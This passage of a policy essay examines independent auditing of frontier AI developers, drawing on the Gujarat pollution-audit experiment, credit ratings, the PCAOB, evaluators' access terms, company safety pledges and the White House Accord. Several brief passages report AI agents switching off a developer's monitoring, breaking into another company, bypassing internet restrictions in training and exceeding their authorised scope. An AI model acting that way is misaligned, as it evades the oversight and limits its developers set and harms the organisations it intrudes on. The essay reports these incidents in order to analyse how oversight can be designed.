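Fathom reaches the opposite conclusion to Sacks. One of its staff argued in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the country is "flying blind" without independent measurement and should create verifiers for that reason. The argument is persuasive if verifiers spend much of their effort improving the tests, but less so if a law attaches legal consequences to the current tests.

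People who want stricter controls than Fathom does also distrust evaluation. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* objects that outside testing lets companies carry on until somebody proves a model dangerous, when the companies should have to prove it safe. It quotes the UK AI Security Institute's statement that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety. Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, worries that the public will trust weak audits too much. Sacks would drop the tests because they prove too little, and these critics would put the burden of proof on the developer for the same reason. Both conclusions depend on how dangerous one thinks the models are, as well as on the limits of the tests.

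The problem is a reason to give auditors and testing offices a narrower job. They can publish what they found, how long they had and what they could not test, without certifying that a model is safe.

### What an audit costs a small company

A $1 million audit costs 5% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 million and 0.005% for one that earns $20 billion. Preparing documents and briefing auditors is also not much less work for a smaller company. A large developer might therefore welcome an expensive rule, as Chesterman suspects. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders sincerely believed their warnings. But a rule can shut out competitors even if its supporters mean well.

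Sacks's argument also involves delay. According to Freedom Bunker's sympathetic profile, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said in August 2026 that a proposed industry body for testing models would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In June he told Fox Business that America was only six to nine months ahead of China (*Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Sacks is a venture capitalist whose investments include Elon Musk's SpaceX, and Musk's AI company would be among those tested.

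Delaying a release costs money. Ball notes that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after its release. If that period lasts six months, a four-week test before release uses up about 15% of it. This would hurt a company with one product more than a company with ten. The effect on the race with China is probably smaller, since engineers can train the next model while evaluators test the last one.

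Current bills mostly exempt small companies from audits. A draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to undergo audits by licensed IVOs, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A $1 million audit would cost such a company less than 0.2% of its revenue. The FRONTIER Act, which followed, would set the IVO threshold ten times as high. Its simpler annual audit would begin at $50 million in revenue, where a $1 million fee is 2%, but only for companies that also spend heavily on AI. The bill also would not create Sacks's queue, because developers would have to file a report when they deploy a model, not get permission beforehand.

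So the bills address the objection about start-ups fairly well. Another objection, from the industry group NetChoice, is that the audits and data-sharing in the June draft could expose trade secrets. A threshold does not reduce that risk for the companies above it.

Incumbents may gain more from arrangements that have no threshold. If hospitals and banks begin to demand audited models, a start-up that trains its own will have to pay for an audit even if the law doesn't require one. The cheapest kind that Brundage and colleagues describe costs $300,000, which would be 3% of $10 million in revenue. A start-up that builds on another company's model could rely partly on that company's report.

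The administration's voluntary testing framework gives larger companies a different advantage, because they can design products to meet a standard that smaller rivals can't read. Nolan reported that officials did not publish the framework's rules and that smaller laboratories objected. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders could not learn which companies had been invited or who the evaluators were. Both objections support a different institution, one that publishes its rules and helps small developers pay for audits.

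### What existing law reaches

In September 2026, David Sacks told CBS News that safety was the AI companies' responsibility and that they did not need the government to step in (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Trump said the same month that the industry already had enough regulation. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also challenged the companies, saying they can slow down without asking Washington.

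Liability law lets courts compensate victims of harms that legislators didn't predict, and it lets companies that expect to pay for harm choose the cheapest way to prevent it. Ball thinks courts are a good way to respond to unforeseen harms while direct regulation is premature. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, told Broadband Breakfast's panel that courts had responded to social media's harms over three decades without a federal framework, most recently in Meta's $17 billion settlement with state attorneys general. The settlement shows that courts can eventually extract large sums, but that this can take a long time.

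The reach of existing law depends on whether somebody notices the harm, can trace it to a company and can collect from it.

| Harm | Law that applies | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself | Product liability and negligence | Relatives must show that the chatbot contributed |
| A company makes false claims about its safeguards | Consumer protection law | Somebody must discover that the claims are false |
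| A fraudster uses a model to deceive people | Criminal law against the fraudster | The developer may owe nothing |
| A developer's agents break into another company | Civil claims, and in some cases hacking law | Hacking offences usually require intent |
| Agents switch off a developer's own monitoring | Disclosure duties in a few states | No outsider can sue, and nobody checks the disclosures |
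| A disaster kills thousands of people | Civil claims | Damages may exceed everything the company owns |

The last gap weakens the incentive to be careful when the potential harm is largest. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $10 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, even though society would gain from spending up to $1 billion.

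Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, adds that a developer about to release a world-changing system might not care about lawsuits. He accepts that such cases are unusual but thinks they include many of the worst outcomes. Ball partly agrees. He told Wiblin that one can make the case that markets, insurance and liability do not deal efficiently with unlikely catastrophes, and that government is best placed to handle them.

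Existing law may therefore make a new regulator unnecessary for harms to identifiable people. Other harms raise Representative Trahan's complaint, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, that no independent auditor verifies developers' safety claims and no federal agency has clear authority to step in.

### Defending society instead of inspecting models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society about as slowly as electricity did, because organisations take decades to reorganise around a new technology. They also think a model often lacks the information needed to prevent misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether its user is a marketer or a thief, but an email filter can check the sender's address and the link. They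 would therefore put most of the defences in the systems that attacks target, in email, software and public health.

They oppose policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands, because they see them as hard to enforce, bad for competition and likely to leave everyone dependent on a few systems, so that one failure spreads widely. Steven Koonin, a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, makes a similar division for different reasons. He thinks governments can regulate the use of AI at home, and are already doing so, but that problems of verification limit what they can do about frontier development (Koonin 2026).

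Ball's plan for countering biological weapons shows how layered defences would work. Developers would monitor how people use their models, companies that make DNA would check customers and screen orders, and public health agencies would watch for new diseases and prepare to make vaccines quickly. Ball concedes that a determined person could get past some of these checks, but prefers several imperfect checks to the intrusive surveillance that a perfect one would require.

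Resilience has the same funding problem as auditing. A city that pays for disease surveillance protects its neighbours too, so each city has a reason to let another pay. Defenders also adopt new technology slowly, while a criminal group can use a model on the day of its release. If a public evaluation body warned hospitals a month earlier that a model could exploit common software, they could use that month to fix it. Society's defences also do little about agents that disable monitoring inside a developer's own network, although better security at Hugging Face might have limited the damage there.

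Narayanan and Kapoor do not reject all four institutions. They recommend more technical expertise in government, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency from developers, which overlap with what Winter and Bullock want. But they would object to a licensing agency and would spend more of the money outside the AI companies.

How much of that money to shift depends on whether the defences fail independently. Suppose a check on the model, a check on DNA orders and a later police investigation each stop 95% of attempts, and that getting past one makes it no easier to get past the others. Then one attempt in 8,000 succeeds. Without the check on the model, one in 400 would succeed, which is twenty times as many, so even people who prefer resilience have a reason to want somebody to test whether that check works.

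## Whether an auditor paid by the company it audits can be independent

Outside testing of a developer's safeguards is useful only if the tester reports what it finds. Under the FRONTIER Act, California's SB 813 and the White House Accord, developers would choose and pay their own auditors. This arrangement, known as "auditee pays", gives auditors a reason to be lenient and lets developers look for lenient ones.

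### How leniency pays

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor makes a profit of 30 a year from a client and hopes to keep it for five more years. The auditor expects a 50% chance of being replaced if it reports a serious fault, so reporting costs it 75 on average. If it says nothing and the fault comes to light, it loses a licence worth 600. At a 5% chance of exposure, saying nothing costs 30 on average, so the auditor says nothing. Reporting becomes more profitable once the chance of exposure passes 12.5%.

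The company can also get a favorable result from honest auditors by choosing among them. Suppose five auditors use different tests, each with a 20% chance of wrongly passing a flawed model. An auditor picked at random would pass the model 20% of the time. But if the company can learn in advance how all five would judge the model, and the tests' errors are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one auditor would pass it, and the company can hire that one.

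Reputation works against both problems. If hospitals and banks know which auditors are strict, a strict auditor's approval is worth more, and the auditor can charge more for it. This protects the public only to the extent that customers can tell a good audit from a bad one, and they usually can't until something goes wrong.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its High Court has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and smoke, and reports to the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, the court barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and made filing false reports grounds for losing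 their certificates.

Plants still chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, which suggests that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution board to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

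- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

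Near the end, the engineers also re-measured a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and other airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which made a plant look legal without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

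That share fell by about 80% under the new rules, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. So the change did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also polluted less. J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the board punished violations. Honest reports changed plants' behaviour where a penalty followed. The board threatened to close or cut off power to most plants that exceeded a limit tenfold, but rarely threatened those slightly over.

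The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The experiment also lasted only two years, and engineers who re-measure the same firms for a decade might start to collude with them.

Gujarat kept the reform. The board approved changes in 2012, according to 3ie, which helped pay for the study, and in 2015 it introduced software that assigns auditors at random. Plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL gives no figures on the accuracy of reports since then. The board had approached the researchers in 2009 because it could not use the reports it was getting. As a government agency, it had both a reason to want independent auditors and the power to impose them on an industry that had gone to court to end the audits.

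An AI regulator could not simply copy the Gujarat reform. An engineer can check a smokestack reading by measuring again ten days later with the same instrument, but AI auditors have no agreed instrument or legal limit. Random assignment also works best with many auditors and many clients. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer, and several of them specialise. The Gujarat board could also shut plants down, and in the year before the study it had cut off power or water to about one in ten. No American agency has such authority over an AI model in December 2026, so honest audits might change developers' behaviour less.

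In one respect, an AI model is easier to check than a factory's smoke, which changes from day to day. A developer can store an exact copy of the model the auditor tested, and a second team can run the same test on it.

### Credit ratings, Enron and the inspectors of auditors

American credit rating agencies have had the same problem on a larger scale. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s the borrowers have mostly paid them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank with a new mortgage security could show it to several agencies and pay only the one whose rating it used. Agencies later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006, according to Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

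Those downgrades don't prove that payment distorted the ratings, because the agencies also badly misjudged the housing market. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that offer stronger evidence. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the staff who monitored ratings judged more accurately than the staff who dealt with business. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree that issuers would pay up front, which made it harder for issuers to pay only for a good rating.

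Enron, an energy company that hid its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of that for work other than the audit. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had a strong reputation to protect. It lost that reputation over Enron and collapsed in 2002.

Congress responded that year by passing a law that created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under the law, companies still paid their auditors, but a committee of independent directors chose the auditor instead of managers. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it declined.

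PCAOB inspectors review a selection of finished audits to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. For years they often found that it did not. They found problems in 39% of the audits they inspected in 2024 and in nearly half of those they inspected in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). These figures overstate the failure rate of ordinary audits, because inspectors mostly pick risky ones. A deficient audit also does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts are false, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte.

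The latest results look much better, at least for the largest firms.

| Firm | Deficient audits, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the improvement. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) suggests another explanation. The SEC oversees the PCAOB and had replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and made it shed staff. The four firms' combined deficiency rate fell to 8%, when the earlier trend pointed to between 14% and 17%. Firms can challenge findings privately before publication,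 and the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, which might mean that some firms had persuaded the board to drop findings. The post admits that this is speculation, and the law keeps the record of any such challenge secret.

Other signs are mixed. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four decades at EY (Dnews, *U.S. Audit Regulator Jim Logothetis Heads to Athens*, 2026), and the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). But Logothetis also wants a permanent inspection programme for the auditors of brokerage firms, where inspectors faulted 66% of the audits they examined in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026). The PCAOB also still has a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for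 2027*, 2026). In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision.

The PCAOB shows that a government can check auditors paid by the companies they audit, and can publish results that embarrass the auditors. It also shows that this oversight can weaken within a couple of years without any change in the law.

### Who pays AI evaluators, and what they may publish

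Organisations that assess AI models are funded by charitable grants and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR says it refuses developers' money, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs their permission to see their next models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill for access may avoid findings that would annoy it. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of them have experienced this pressure themselves.

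Developers and evaluators usually negotiate each contract in private, so outsiders rarely learn its scope, what the evaluator could see or whether it was free to publish. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them. Some evaluators have had more freedom. METR once read the full version of a developer's safety document and could say publicly whether the company's deletions from the published version were reasonable. OpenAI, however, kept control over what Apollo may see under their November agreement.

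Nothing suggests that these groups invent results, as some Gujarat auditors seem to have done. An AI evaluator under pressure is more likely to accept a narrow question, a short deadline or a limit on what it can publish. Repeating its tests would not reveal these concessions, because every number in the report could still be correct, so readers would need to know what the evaluator asked for and did not get.

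Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then approve them. A second auditor makes a related argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), that rules would protect careful auditors from careless competitors who undercut them. The prices in Gujarat suggest that such undercutting is a real danger.

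Both writers have a commercial interest. Desai runs Schellman, which offers accredited AI assurance, and stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring it work. Those rules could also exclude research groups that understand models well but have never held an accountant's accreditation. Desai says the industry needs both kinds of expertise.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards. It would have far fewer audits to inspect than the PCAOB, so it could redo much of each one instead of inspecting only a sample. But it would have trouble finding inspectors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on this kind of evaluation, and most of the qualified candidates would have worked for the auditors or the developers.

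### Other ways to choose and pay

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular alternative to having the audited company pay its auditor, because there is so little evidence on the other options. Each of those would require some people to give up something they have now.

| Remedy | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What people would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A lottery among qualified auditors | The developer, at a fixed price | Developers lose their choice; auditors lose steady clients |
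| Levy-funded pool | Whoever runs the pool | All developers | Developers lose control of the fee; a public body has to take on the work |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through premiums | Developers pay more and open their records; insurers take on a risk they have been avoiding |
| Public auditors | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Developers show secrets to the state; private auditors lose the most sensitive work |

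**Random assignment** of auditors has the best evidence, but American industries have resisted it. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to some securities, but the final law replaced this with a study. AI developers would have an extra objection, since this year's auditor might work for a rival next year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would also help with AI. There are so few AI auditors that the random choice might be among only two or three for each kind of risk.

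A levy would be cheap for the industry. One hundredth of 1% of the $527 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026 would raise about $53 million, five times CAISI's budget. But a levy changes only who pays. If each developer could still pick its auditor, it could pick a lenient one. If the developers' trade body ran the pooled money, they would choose their auditors together. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the PCAOB, but the SEC still cut the PCAOB's budget.

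*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers and republished by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes mandatory insurance. An insurer that has to pay for accidents loses money if its inspector misses a fault. Suppose it covers a developer for $1 billion and there is a 1% chance of a full claim each year, so its expected cost is $10 million a year. If a $2 million inspection halves that chance, the insurer saves $5 million in expected claims, or $3 million after paying for the inspection. Another post from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of car insurers, which have promoted safety training and devices that monitor driving because fewer crashes mean fewer claims.

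Insurance is less promising for rare disasters. A careless insurer could skip the inspection, charge the same premium as a careful one and still have a 60% chance of going 50 years without a claim. An insurer also has no financial reason to care how far damage exceeds the $1 billion it covers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that the market for cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers still never learned to verify their customers' precautions. Insurers can't currently see which AI models their customers use or whether those customers' safeguards exist.

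Some versions of the idea spread the risk further. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout (2024) would have the government cover the largest losses and charge developers a fee based on their risk. Taxpayers would carry the remaining risk, and Trout accepts that no government could pay for a catastrophe that threatened humanity's existence.

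Public auditors have no client to please. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, and found that governments tend to do more of the work themselves where the risks are severe and the information is sensitive, as in nuclear security and aviation. They recommend that public bodies run the safety tests that need access to a model's inner workings, and that supervised private firms audit governance and ordinary security. Their study doesn't show whether public auditing works better. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40, assuming $250,000 per person.

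Spot checks would require less of everyone than changing who chooses and pays auditors. Near the end of the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more accurately, even at plants that still chose and paid them, if engineers had recently re-measured their work. Duflo and colleagues treat this evidence as tentative and expect re-measurement alone to have a weak effect, because auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win clients. For AI, a public evaluation body could repeat some of an auditor's tests on a stored copy of the same model while developers went on choosing their auditors. It would also need to read the auditor's contract to find out what the auditor had not been allowed to test.

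## Whether AI companies keep commitments that cost them

A developer that lets a public body repeat its auditor's tests can withdraw permission once the results become awkward. No US federal law requires frontier developers to accept outside checks, so existing checks last only as long as the companies want them. Companies have made safety promises since 2023, and we learn more from the ones that were expensive to keep, because a company will keep a cheap promise whatever its motives.

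Suppose a developer would lose 100 in customers, staff and goodwill if people learned it had broken a promise. If there is a 10% chance of anyone finding out, it will keep only promises that cost less than 10. An outsider who can read its records and publish findings might raise that chance to 80%, and the developer would then keep promises that cost up to 80. The last column of the table therefore matters as much as the third.

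| Promise or step | Date | What keeping it cost | Kept or changed by early December 2026 | Who verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven companies: outside testing before release and protection of model weights | July 2023 | Testing time and security spending | Partly kept; little public evidence on weights | Academics, from public documents |
| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing for research on controlling very capable AI | July 2023 | A fifth of the computing it had then secured | Not kept, according to people who knew the team | Journalists |
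| Anthropic: no more powerful models unless safeguards keep up | September 2023 | Possibly its place in the race | Dropped in February 2026 | Anyone who compares the versions |
| Sixteen companies: publish safety frameworks, and halt a model whose risks they cannot control | May 2024 | Little to publish; a whole model to halt | Mostly published, some late; no known halt under the clause | METR counted frameworks; nobody checks the risk thresholds |
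| OpenAI: pause in some training after the Hugging Face attack | August 2026 | Two weeks of training and a delay to its largest run | Carried out, then ended | OpenAI alone |
| Anthropic: pause in riskier training and outside cyber tests | August 2026 | Several weeks of that work | Carried out | Anthropic alone |
| OpenAI: pause in work where its best models use tools | September 2026 | Training time | Announced, with no fixed end | OpenAI alone |
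| Anthropic: employee-like access for outside evaluators | September 2026 | Exposure of secrets and unwelcome findings | Largely kept for METR; narrower for others | METR, which can publish |
| OpenAI: the same access | September 2026 | The same | Narrower than promised | The evaluators, who published their terms |
| Six companies: the White House Accord | September 2026 | Fees, staff time and access | First deadlines fall on 31 December | Nobody has the job |

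### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the Biden White House presented its 2023 agreement as a step towards an executive order and legislation. More companies joined later, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Outsiders cannot tell whether a zero reflects secrecy or poor security.

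Companies kept the promise of outside testing more visibly, though often on a small scale. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British institutes had all tested its o3 model before release. METR had much less time with o3 than with earlier models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots. As late as June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

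In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before a summit in Paris the following February. METR counted twelve companies with such frameworks in 2025, but two of those, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original 16. xAI had only a draft by the deadline, missed its own date for the final version and published it in August 2025. No company appears to have invoked the costly part of the Seoul text, a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if its risks could not be kept below the company's own thresholds.

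OpenAI's failure to provide promised computing power is the clearest case, because the promise specified an amount. The company said in 2023 that it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

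### A dropped promise and several pauses

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025, allowing it to loosen requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

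Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model predicts this change, since how cautious a leader can be without losing the race depends on the size of its lead. Dropping the promise also hurt Anthropic less than secretly breaking it would have, because the company changed the text openly and no outsider could show that a pause had been due.

The new policy relies more on published risk reports, which outsiders can check. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier pilot report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR considered five passages that the public could not read, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. So Anthropic gave up a demanding promise that was hard to verify, while doing more to keep a less demanding one that METR could verify.

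Six months later, both companies stopped work they could have continued. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to Axios and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments for several weeks.

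OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, after an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions. The pause covered tool use by OpenAI's most capable models in training, testing and operation. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

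These pauses are the best evidence that companies sometimes accept a real cost. They are weaker evidence that a company would pause without public pressure, because each followed an incident that had embarrassed the company or soon would. They lasted weeks, whereas Anthropic's old promise could have meant a halt of months while rivals continued. Outsiders know of the pauses only from the companies. A developer could describe an ordinary gap between training runs as a pause, and nobody outside could check its computing logs.

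### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a developer, on its premises or systems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators and wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment and give evaluators "employee-like access".

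Three weeks later both companies were asking evaluators to accept strict editorial control, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would further limit the supply of evaluators, of whom there are only a few hundred in the world. Anthropic said the account did not fairly describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

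RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, describes how OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public data. The researchers said their main conclusions did not change.

Anthropic then moved closer to keeping its pledge. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work with employee-like access. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and that METR can publicly dispute a redaction.

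Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the company's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* (Chen, 2026) reported that Anthropic's first choice, announced in September, was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, yet Accenture has been its commercial partner since 2025 and sells services built on its models.

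OpenAI's programme began a month later, with more restrictions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assignments and access limits differ. METR chooses its own priorities, but only within one large training run. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months to test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's job looks much like contract work.

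Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of terms from any of the four. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December and take no pay, although OpenAI covers the computing and equipment. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which helps expose the quiet concessions that repeated tests would miss. OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and Transluce can report whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

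It cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction matters more than the redactions because outsiders can test a released model but have no other way to learn about an unreleased one. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority will see them.

Similarly, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee without prior approval approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer therefore could not warn Apollo about a disabled monitor without the company's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR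 that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily inviting good evaluators, but concludes that it has not met Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, which is a weaker promise than Altman's.

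Anthropic's arrangement with METR has already caused the company some discomfort. In November METR reported on how much Anthropic's use of AI had sped up its model development, and NPR found that the report had led to calls for new regulation. A harder test would come if METR concluded that Anthropic should delay a release.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six company leaders signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The leaders were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Elon Musk (xAI, which the White House has since listed as SpaceX). Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord.

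The Accord recommends four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports and makes sure that problems are put right.

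The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. The document creates no legal duty, names no supervising agency and sets no penalty, according to the National Law Review. It also doesn't require anyone to publish an audit. The board committee must see the auditor's findings, but the document gives it no instructions for what to do if the auditor finds a serious fault. A company that falsely claimed to have complied might still face a consumer protection case, so the promise has slightly more legal weight than the text alone gives it.

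The administration preferred a voluntary accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Eastland reported that Trump told reporters the Accord was "almost like a constitution". However, any party can leave the Accord without consequence, so it does not solve the commitment problem.

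For two months the Accord had no dates. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on some, which CNA (2026) lists:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
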